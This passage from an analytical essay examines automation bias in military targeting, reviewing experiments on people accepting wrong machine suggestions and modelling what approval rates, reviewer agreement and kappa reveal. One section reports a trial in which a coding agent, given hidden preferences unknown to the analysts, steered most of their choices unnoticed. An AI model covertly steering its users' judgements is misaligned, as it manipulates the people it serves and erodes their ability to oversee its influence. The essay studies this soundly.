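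The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed most of them. Skitka wanted to know whether people in this position don't look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it. She gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reports a fire in one engine and the gauges show that the other is failing. She told them how reliable each source was, and they mostly chose the more reliable one, with no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check. But the students had all the evidence on the page in front of them, so the scenario can't show how people treat contradictory readings while they are busy.

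Manzey and colleagues studied how people check a machine's diagnoses. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and gave most of them an aid that diagnosed faults. Students could test a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students accepted it. Seven of them had not finished the checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. The students who caught the error had spent longer on the readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

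The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In a second experiment with 88 students, they stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked each student what they had seen. They conclude from the two experiments that people can make commission errors by checking too little, by checking without attention, or by noticing the contradiction and disregarding it. Skitka's answer therefore covers only part of the problem.

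In terms of the model, an analyst who approves without looking at the source image is copying. So is one who looks at it but takes nothing in, even if a log shows that they opened it. An analyst who notices a contradiction and approves anyway has formed their own reading, but the approval doesn't show it.

### One candidate on the screen

The omission errors in the flight simulator were avoidable because the gauges were in plain view. By contrast, Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes in *The Triage Trap* (2026) a system that shows a single "best" target and filters out the competing ones before anybody sees them. The commander's task is reduced from choosing among options to approving the only one shown. Talbert argues that this is not automation bias, which he defines as giving the wrong weight to options one can see, and that training people to be sceptical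 won't fix it.

His distinction works better for commission errors than for omission errors. Omission errors, in which people miss something the aid did not flag, are already one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's definition of automation bias, and a display that hides the alternatives makes them unavoidable. Still, he is right that the remedy differs, because a sceptical student could have looked at the gauges, but a commander, however sceptical, can't weigh a target that the software dropped.

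Talbert's main example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance feeds for a man from the other team. The man left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and the system demoted that feed in favour of others where it had more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk only after another sensor picked up signs that he had left. Talbert offers the story as an illustration, and one exercise can't show how common the problem is.

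A display can hide other candidate vehicles or other possible identifications of the same vehicle. If an analyst sees only one candidate and judges it carefully, the approval may be good evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, but it is no evidence that this was the right vehicle to look at. If the software scored the vehicle as 55 per cent launcher and 40 per cent lorry, and the screen shows only "launcher", the analyst loses the most useful hint about what to check. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require systems to show competing hypotheses.

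### Workload and the difficulty of checking

People monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, according to a review of the experiments by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. That is a concern for a targeting cell that aims to make a thousand decisions an hour, although Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that time limits, workload and stress can reduce over-reliance as well as increase it.

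People are also more likely to skip a check that takes more effort. Manzey's students looked at more than 90 per cent of the readings they needed overall, but they cut corners on the most complex faults, where a proper check meant intervening in the system and watching what happened. Students with the most automated aid, which would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis, cut corners most. For an image analyst, the equivalent check might be requesting a second satellite pass or calling someone who knows the area. If analysts skipped these checks, they would copy the software most often in the cases where it probably errs most.

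*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a large randomised experiment, gives some idea of which machine errors people miss. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement, attributed to an AI, of the company's emissions for a certain year and category, and marked each statement correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make on this task, and had expert answers to score against.

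Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors in which a figure was mistyped, for instance with two digits swapped, and about 77 per cent of those in which it came from the wrong row or column. When spotting the error required an understanding of the reporting rules, they caught 31 per cent. An approval in this experiment was therefore decent evidence against typing mistakes but poor evidence against conceptual ones. Participants did not always accept suggestions that were hard to check, however. Only 21 per cent marked one suggestion correct, although it was right for a technical reason that few participants knew.

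The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. Participants might have missed the conceptual errors anyway, so the 31 per cent could reflect ignorance of the rules more than any influence from the AI's answer. Beck and colleagues list this among their study's limitations.

### The cost of saying no

Approving a recommendation is usually less work than rejecting it. Talbert gives the example of an interface that takes one click to approve a target and five to question it. He adds that career risk and unit evaluations also encourage approval, because hesitating makes an officer visibly slow, and officers rarely have to explain why they approved a plausible target.

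Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this burden. They randomly assigned half of the participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions. They let more wrong ones through but wrongly rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same, at 68 per cent compared with 66 in the raw figures. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for who the participants were. As with the easily satisfied analyst in the anchoring example, the standard for approval shifted, here because of a text box rather than a label. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the extra typing was harmless, although it had changed what an approval meant.

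The researchers also offered half of the participants a 75 pence bonus if they ranked in the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference, as with Tversky and Kahneman's payoffs, though such a small prize is a weak test of incentives. Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable as an experimental condition had no significant effect either. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

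Organisations can discourage disagreement without forbidding it. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air defence systems that work in similar ways, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics described its training as rote drills. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents, a human operator confirmed an engagement against a track that the machine had misidentified. These are among the few publicly documented cases of a wrong approval in war.

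The Navy gave several sailors the job of identifying each track and taught them that the equipment might be at fault. That culture can also lead people to reject correct information. In 1988, while fighting Iranian ships, the crew of the USS Vincennes reported a military aircraft descending, although AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew shot down the plane, an Iranian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people.

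### Deferring for good reasons

Some people accept a machine's answers because they think well of machines. A week before the task, Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical participants were more accurate. They caught more of the wrong suggestions but also rejected more of the right ones. The researchers call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. They could not assign attitudes at random, so something associated with scepticism, such as a habit of checking things, may explain the difference.

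Such trust is reasonable only if it responds to evidence about the machine. The same experiment tested this by making the first three suggestions all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The two groups treated the next seven tables alike. They may have judged each table afresh, as the researchers suggest, or many may not have noticed the early errors. In Manzey's second experiment, by contrast, students worked with one aid for up to two hours, and a failure of the aid changed their behaviour more than a run of good performance did.

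*Reasoned deference* is approving a machine's suggestions because trust in the machine is justified. The analyst in the cascade example approves everything because that produces fewer mistakes. Skitka's students deferred for the same reason when she told them how reliable each source was. This is a separate cause of approval from automation bias because the analyst has made no error of reasoning, so a warning about bias should not change their mind.

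Approving everything can make an analyst's decisions more accurate, but it doesn't make the approvals better labels. With the figures from that example, an analyst who relies only on their own reading makes 850 correct decisions in 1,000, and one who approves everything makes 900. But the first analyst's 220 rejections include 85 of the software's 100 errors, while the second analyst catches none of them.

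Reasoned deference also depends on knowledge that can go out of date. Suppose snow, which caused trouble for Maven's algorithms in Ukraine, cuts the software's precision from 0.90 to 0.60. The analyst's own reading, if the snow hasn't affected it, is now the better guide. But an analyst who approves everything no longer collects the evidence needed to notice the change, and the record of approvals looks the same as before.

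## How often do people go along with machine suggestions that are wrong?

To estimate how often people copy a machine's suggestions, an evaluator needs cases where the machine was wrong, because someone who agrees with a correct suggestion may have reached the same answer independently. In the field, nobody knows at the time which suggestions are wrong, but experimenters do because they write them. In experiments, people go along with wrong suggestions anywhere from less than a tenth of the time to well over half. The rate varies partly because of differences in the tasks, in how the researchers counted, and in the order in which people saw things.

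In an *answer-first* experiment, participants judge the evidence alone, then see the machine's suggestion and may change their answer. The first answer is a blind label, and researchers measure deference by how often participants abandon it. In a *suggestion-first* experiment, participants see the suggestion before answering, like an analyst who opens an image with a yellow box already on it. The flight-simulator, life-support and emissions-table experiments were all suggestion-first. The military identification experiments described next are closer to targeting in subject, but their procedure differs because they are answer-first.

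### West Point cadets and aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test on soldiers. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail.

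After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could still check every feature against a guide. They answered, then usually saw a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and chose at random whether it was right.

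In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which count the same mistakes as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

Even the higher figures probably understate deference, because they seem to include rounds where the participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the wrong advice, leaving nothing to switch. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice 20 times in 516 rounds. The advice was wrong in about half of those rounds, or 258, which gives a rate of 7.8 per cent. This is close to the published 8.3, which suggests that the paper counts every round with wrong advice. A test of deference should include only the rounds where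 the person was right and the machine then contradicted them. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, 77 per cent were right for cadets and 52 per cent for the public. Dividing the figures by those shares gives the last row below.

| Rounds counted (easier rounds, AI advice) | Cadets who switched to wrong advice | Public who switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
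| Rounds where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds where the advice was wrong and the first answer right (estimate) | about 11% | about 35% |

The practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features, so the estimates are rough. The public's score of 52 per cent is barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart lose nothing by taking advice, so the public's 35 per cent is weak evidence about people who can read the pictures.

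The paper's other main result is that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. It reports "algorithm aversion", meaning rejection of correct AI advice, in 44.4 per cent of rounds with cadets and 45.1 per cent of rounds with members of the public. If that were right, an analyst's rejection would be poor evidence that the software had made a mistake.

The counts don't support reading the 44.4 per cent as the rate at which cadets refused a correction. The figure is 229 rounds out of 516. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and 44 per cent of rounds had AI advice, which makes 519. So the 516 must be more or less all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice repeated the cadet's first answer. The same calculation for the public gives 1,580, close to the paper's 1,592. The advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds. If all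 229 "rejections" were refusals of a correction, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost 90 per cent of those 258 rounds, although they got 77 per cent right in practice.

More likely, the paper counts a rejection whenever the advice was right and the person did not switch, even if their first answer was already right. This is inferred from the published numbers, not stated in the paper, but it fits the paper's definition of following advice as switching to match it. On that reading, most of the cases counted as "aversion" are ones where the person already agreed with the advice. Cadets had perhaps 60 cases where correct advice could have fixed a wrong answer, and they may have refused it in about half, but small changes in the assumptions change that fraction a lot. The paper therefore offers little evidence for its conclusion that cadets are as averse to good advice as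 the public.

The difference between cadets and the public in following bad advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets more careful, but say they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Cadets volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and 45 per cent of those invited finished. They were also much better at the task. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

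The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). These rates are on a scale about half that of the paper's summary table, and the paper does not explain why, so only the comparison is safe to use. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference, so some of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to any second opinion.

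### Nine thousand adults

The 702 members of the public came from an earlier and larger survey. In it, Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024).

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Each round had two possible answers and the advice was right at random half the time, so it contradicted the first answer half the time, however accurate the person was. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, people gave way in about 46 per cent of the rounds where it disagreed. This figure covers right and wrong advice, human and machine advisers, and hard rounds where hidden features made checking impossible, so it measures people's willingness to change their answers more than their error.

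The survey's main finding is that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. Skill at the task made a similar difference. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

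A figure in the appendix bears more directly on how much an approval is worth. It shows, for people who had done badly in practice, what share of the switches prompted by an algorithm turned a wrong answer into a right one. Among those with little AI background the share was about half, as expected if people guessed and then switched blindly. Among those with the most background it was nearly 70 per cent. They took advice more selectively, which matters more for the value of their final answers than how often they took it.

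### Simulated drone strikes

Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, and colleagues (2024) found much higher rates. According to the Houston Herald, they ran two experiments, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. They then saw eight aerial images, one after another for 650 milliseconds each, marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol, and had to identify a target. A robot or a plain text interface then agreed or disagreed, and participants had two chances to change their minds.

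The machine's advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their decision 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. If participants reversed at the first experiment's rate regardless of who was right, their accuracy would fall to about 58 per cent across all decisions and about 47 per cent across those where the machine disagreed. The reported fall is therefore what one would expect if participants hardly distinguished good advice from bad.

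These reversal rates are several times the cadets' estimated 11 per cent. One difference is that the cadets in the easier rounds had a guide to check against, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image shown for two thirds of a second. Someone with a faint memory may reasonably give weight to a confident partner that seems to have seen the same picture. The robot also applied some social pressure, with remarks such as "I hope you are right". An image analyst can usually look at the picture again, so 58 per cent is a poor estimate for a targeting cell unless the pace of work leaves no time to do so.

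People who changed their minds did not become significantly more confident, which suggests that many gave way without being persuaded. People were also less likely to reverse a first judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". This is mildly reassuring, because the dangerous approvals in targeting are those that override a judgement of "civilian", but this resistance did not keep accuracy from falling.

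### Mammograms

In an older study of professionals, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, before choosing their own. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

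When the machine's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced group 25 per cent and the very experienced group 45 per cent.

Not all of those errors were deference. The scale has several categories, so a radiologist could choose a wrong category other than the suggested one. No group read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how hard the 12 cases were. But the researchers chose at random which mammograms got a wrong suggestion, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy from 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. The radiologists saw a run of good suggestions followed by some bad ones, as an analyst might with new software.

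### Analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

The newest evidence comes from professional analysts, though they worked in statistics, not imagery. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, published by Anthropic on 27 October 2026, describes a randomised trial with 50 of them. Each analysed data with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and advised a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advisory scheme.

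The work involved four choices with two defensible options each, such as how to measure a farm's productivity or which method of comparison to use. For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. They gave the agent this preference in instructions that the analysts did not know about. They also instructed it to argue honestly and to give way if the data were clearly against the preferred option (Cornelißen 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*).

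Participants in the trial chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, where no influence would give 50. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the figures for each choice, from 92 per cent for the productivity measure down to 81 per cent for which farms to include. Neither option was wrong, so this is not a rate of following wrong advice. Because a coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, the trial can measure influence without a correct answer. An analyst who copies takes whichever option the agent favours, while one who decides alone takes option A equally often either way. The copy rate is therefore the difference between how often people choose A when the agent favours it and how often they choose A when it favours B. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, puts that difference at 72 percentage points.

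"Copying" here includes being persuaded. An analyst who found the agent's reasons convincing had used some judgement, but the other group found the opposite reasons just as convincing. An analyst's choice is therefore better evidence of how the coin landed than of what was in the data.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports how often analysts changed their choice after stating a preference and then hearing an AI agent make its case. They switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent favoured the other option, and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed with them.

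The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. Analysts backed expansion 54 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 36 per cent when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. By then they had their own estimate and a threshold to compare it with. But the earlier choices had shaped that estimate. In what Herdagdelen and colleagues call an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common one. Similarly, an officer who carefully weighs a final target list may be relying on a machine's earlier choices.

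Asking the analysts afterwards would have revealed little of this. When they explained their decisions, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Analysts who record their reasons in a targeting log could likewise repeat the software's reasons without mentioning the software.

The trial is limited because it covered one task and one model, the researchers deliberately made the agent's preferences strong, and they registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The task also involved judgement calls without a right answer, where people have the least basis for rejecting a suggestion. Identifying a vehicle as a tank is different because it has a right answer, although deciding whether the vehicle is worth striking may not.

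### What answering first changes

These rates are easier to compare in the earlier example of the blind analyst and software with a precision of 0.80. In that example, a reversal rate from an answer-first experiment is equivalent to a copy rate. This is because an analyst who gives way in some share of disagreements approves right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as one who copies that share of all recommendations and judges the rest alone.

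| Experiment | Order | Rate | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Probability right after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | – | 0 | 5.67 | 0.96 |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Answer first | 0.11 | 3.6 | 0.93 |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Answer first | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Answer first | 0.46 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | Answer first | 0.58 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
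| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Mixed | 0.72 | 1.3 | 0.83 |

This table, like the earlier one of copy rates, assumes that people defer equally often to right and wrong advice. The cadets probably deferred more often to right advice, so their approvals would be somewhat more informative than the table shows. Approvals at the rates in the last two rows would add little to the software's precision.

The answer-first rows would probably show more copying if people had seen the suggestion first, because answering first forces them to look at the image. Suppose an analyst gives way in only 11 per cent of disagreements, like the cadets, but approves half of a long queue without opening the images. Their copy rate is then about 0.56, and an approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An answer-first experiment on the same analyst would still give a rate of 11 per cent.

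Recording a first answer also gives people a position to defend. The West Point screen showed participants their first answer again before the final decision, so they could keep it by repeating it. On a targeting screen, the machine's answer stands unless the analyst changes it. Answering first also keeps the machine's suggestion from anchoring a person's first reading of the picture.

In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already taken a side ended on the agent's side 60 per cent of the time when it opposed them and 94 per cent when it agreed. A coin flip decided which side the agent took, so these average to roughly 77 per cent, compared with 86 per cent over all decisions. Analysts who had not yet taken a side must therefore have followed the agent more than 86 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that committing first gives some protection, but the researchers did not choose who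 committed, and those who did may have been surer of themselves.

These experiments could also overstate how often analysts accept wrong labels. Showing people a contradiction and asking for their "final answer" suggests that they should reconsider, and Holbrook's robot gave them two chances to do so. An analyst who meets a wrong label in a queue gets no such prompt and might just reject it. A fair test would give similar people the same pictures, showing the machine's label to some before they answer and to others after, and none of these experiments did that.

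### Students, survey panels and working analysts

None of these participants was a working targeting analyst, and the differences are large enough that no single rate carries over.

Skill may affect how often people follow wrong suggestions. Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public partly on the ground that there was "no reason to assume" that people who identify aircraft for a living would behave differently. The later West Point paper, which shares two authors with that survey, undercuts this, since its cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference between cadets and analysts with years of experience could be just as large. The radiologists' results suggest that experts defer less, but they also show that experts can still defer a good deal.

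Motivation also differs between the cadets and working analysts. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and earned them 0.1 per cent of the available course points. Someone rushing to finish may keep their first answer because changing it is a bother, which would make them look independent. Working analysts know that an error could kill someone, but they also have quotas, supervisors and a constant queue. A survey with only a handful of rounds can't show how people respond to suggestions in the sixth hour of a shift.

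The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was also no better than chance, and participants had only a sentence or a robot's manner to judge it by. Analysts get to know their software over months and may have good reasons to trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. On that evidence, analysts using good software could defer to its rare mistakes at a higher rate than any of the aircraft or drone experiments measured. Analysts who had seen their software fail often, like the operators who disconnected the early Maven in Somalia, would probably defer less.

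## What does a high approval rate show, and do more reviewers help?

The easiest figure to get from an accept or reject record is the approval rate, the share of recommendations that analysts accepted. A manager who sees 94 per cent might conclude that the software is right about 94 per cent of the time. In the copy model, though, the rate depends on four things:

approval rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

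Here *c* is the copy rate, *p* is the software's precision, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which analysts approve right and wrong recommendations when they judge for themselves. The recorded approval rate is a single number that depends on all four unknowns, so very different situations can produce the same rate.

| Precision | Copy rate | Approved when analysts look | Approval rate | Wrong recommendations approved, per 1,000 | Share of approvals that are right |
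|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.991 | 0 | 95% of right, 5% of wrong | 94.2% | fewer than 1 | 0.9995 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 85% of right, 15% of wrong | 94.2% | 166 | 0.824 |
| 0.50 | 0.884 | 85% of right, 15% of wrong | 94.2% | 451 | 0.522 |

Analysts reject 58 of every 1,000 recommendations in all three rows. About 50 of those rejections are mistakes by the analysts when the software is nearly perfect, while about 49 catch real errors when the software is right half the time.

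If analysts who look for themselves approve 85 per cent of correct recommendations and 15 per cent of wrong ones, an approval rate of 94.2 per cent is compatible with any level of software precision. Perfect software would produce that rate if the analysts copied its label 61 per cent of the time, and software that was always wrong would produce it if they copied 93 per cent of the time. But analysts working blind would approve at most 85 per cent of recommendations, so a rate of 94.2 per cent means that they are copying at least 61 per cent of the time, or that seeing the label has made them easier to satisfy. An evaluator who knows how analysts perform blind can therefore treat a very high approval rate as evidence of deference.

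Changes in the approval rate are hard to interpret too. Suppose bad weather cuts the software's precision from 0.80 to 0.60. Blind analysts would approve 57 per cent of recommendations instead of 71, which a manager would notice. Analysts who copy the software 80 per cent of the time would approve 91.4 per cent instead of 94.2, which the manager could mistake for ordinary fluctuation. If the software stayed the same but tired analysts began copying it 90 per cent of the time, the rate would rise to 97.1 per cent, and the manager might think the software had improved.

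### Agreement between analysts

A manager who distrusts the approval rate could have two analysts review the same recommendations and see how often they agree. But the raw agreement rate is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two analysts who each approved 94.2 per cent of recommendations at random would agree 89 per cent of the time.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

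kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave answers at random but in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can change how reliable reviewers appear. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether criticisms in peer reviews were correct. On 568 criticisms written by human reviewers, they agreed 84.7 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 83 per cent, as expected if both scientists called roughly nine criticisms in ten correct. Gwet's AC1, which assumes that chance agreement is low when one answer dominates, was 0.81 on the same data. On the usual verbal scales, agreement was "slight"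 by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The same problem would arise in measuring agreement between targeting analysts who approve nearly everything.

Neither statistic measures accuracy. In the copy model with a precision of 0.80, two analysts would compare as follows.

| How the two analysts work | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of each analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blind | 74.5% | 0.38 | 85% |
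| Both copy 80% of the time, at separate moments | 89.7% | 0.06 | 81% |
| Both copy the same 80% of recommendations | 94.9% | 0.53 | 81% |

When analysts copy the machine's recommendations, they become less accurate and their raw agreement rises, whether they copy the same recommendations or different ones. If they copy different ones, kappa falls because their few rejections rarely coincide. If they copy the same ones, kappa rises above its value under blind review because they reject only recommendations that both of them studied.

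Kappa rises more reliably when the software's answer varies from case to case, as it would if analysts reviewed everything the software classified. If the software calls half the objects targets and is right 80 per cent of the time, kappa is 0.49 for two blind analysts and 0.79 for two who each copy the software's answer 80 per cent of the time, even if they do so at separate moments. The copying analysts agree more because they read the same answer off the screen, but each is again only 81 per cent accurate.

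In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), full agreement among five annotators rose from 8 to 38 per cent when software pre-filled its suggestions. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal. Software had already proposed segments for half of each person's videos. Agreement between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, was 0.67 with the proposals and 0.62 without. Agreement with a consensus of all the annotators, which stands in for accuracy here, was nearly the same, at 0.64 with the proposals and 0.63 without.

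The researchers conclude that the proposals made people more consistent without distorting their judgement. But three of the six people whose labels formed the consensus on each video had seen the proposals. Any bias the proposals introduced into those three people's labels would also have shifted the consensus, so the test could have missed it. A comparison with the three unassisted annotators alone would have been more informative.

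People also move towards a suggestion when it is probably wrong. In a news classification task, *The explanation makes sense* (2026) found that seeing GPT's suggestions raised participants' agreement with them by 12.76 per cent in cases where GPT differed from the reference labels. The paper adds that this can't be called inappropriate reliance without a defensible benchmark, which is a reasonable caveat for a subjective task. Even when experts make their forecasts separately, agreement among them does not predict how well the panel performs, according to Cooke's (2025) comparison of forecasts with outcomes in *Wisdom or Madness*.

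### Three approvals of the same recommendation

An organisation might instead require several people to approve each recommendation. How much this helps depends on whether they copy the machine, and whether they do so on the same recommendations.

At the same starting precision of 0.80, the odds that a recommendation is correct are 4 to 1. If three blind reviewers all approve it, and their errors are independent of each other's and of the software's, each approval multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of 5.67. The odds rise to about 728 to 1, or a probability of 0.999.

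If each reviewer copies 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, each approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.17, and three approvals raise the probability to 0.865. About eleven such approvals would provide as much evidence as a single blind one.

Reviewers may well copy the same recommendations, for instance because the software displays high confidence in them, or because they arrive during the same busy hour. In the extreme case, all three copy the same 80 per cent and study the rest separately. The chance that all three approve is then

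0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85³ = 0.923 if the recommendation is right

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15³ = 0.801 if it is wrong

The likelihood ratio is 1.15, which raises the probability that the recommendation is right to only 0.822. A single approval from one of these reviewers raises it to 0.824, so the other two have added nothing.

The probability that the recommendation is correct even falls slightly as unanimous approvals accumulate, because unanimity makes it more likely that every reviewer copied the software without checking. The chance of this is 85 per cent after one approval and 89 per cent after three. After ten unanimous approvals, the probability that the recommendation is correct would be 0.808, and with more reviewers it would fall towards 0.80, the software's accuracy alone.

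To an evaluator who knew how these reviewers worked, a two-to-one vote for approval would be much better evidence than a unanimous one, although most approval procedures would trust the unanimous vote more. If two reviewers approve and one rejects, the rejection shows that this was one of the recommendations they studied, so the two approvals were real judgements. One approval cancels the rejection, and the other raises the probability to 0.958.

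### The effective number of opinions

Statisticians have a general formula for how much overlapping opinions are worth. Suppose *n* people each make an error with the same variance, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of their average error is the variance of one person's error multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. With independent people, it would be divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as good as the actual group:

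effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of independent reviewers is *n* when *r* is 0, and 1 when *r* is 1, however many people take part. For values of *r* in between, it cannot exceed 1/*r*, so a group whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is never equivalent to more than two independent people.

The formula dates back at least to the 1960s. Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) derives it for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. It describes the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein's *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) calls the result surprising and concludes that an extra correlated expert usually adds very little.

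Experts' opinions are often correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures overstate how far the experts' errors overlap, because two experts who were always right would have a correlation of 1 without making any errors. The formula needs the correlation between errors, which an evaluator can compute only by knowing the truth. The paper also quotes an earlier list by Winkler of causes of correlation, which includes common training, shared data and the use of "similar aids". Analysts who take the same course and review the same picture in the same software share all three.

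In the paper's model, judges' opinions also become less correlated when the judges are less reliable. A low correlation between analysts may therefore mean only that they are careless in different ways. The paper also discusses earlier work by Hogarth, who found that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation is more valuable than adding the one with the best individual record. A targeting cell would then gain more from a reviewer who uses a different source, such as radio intercepts, than from another good image analyst.

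Recent tests of AI models that judge other models' answers show how large the loss can be. Researchers can run many such judges on thousands of cases with known answers, though the results can't supply a value of *r* for human analysts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth for each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the same formula, which Kohli credits to a 1965 work by Leslie Kish, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and a panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for independent judges of the same individual accuracy. All nine were wrong on 51 items,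 whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

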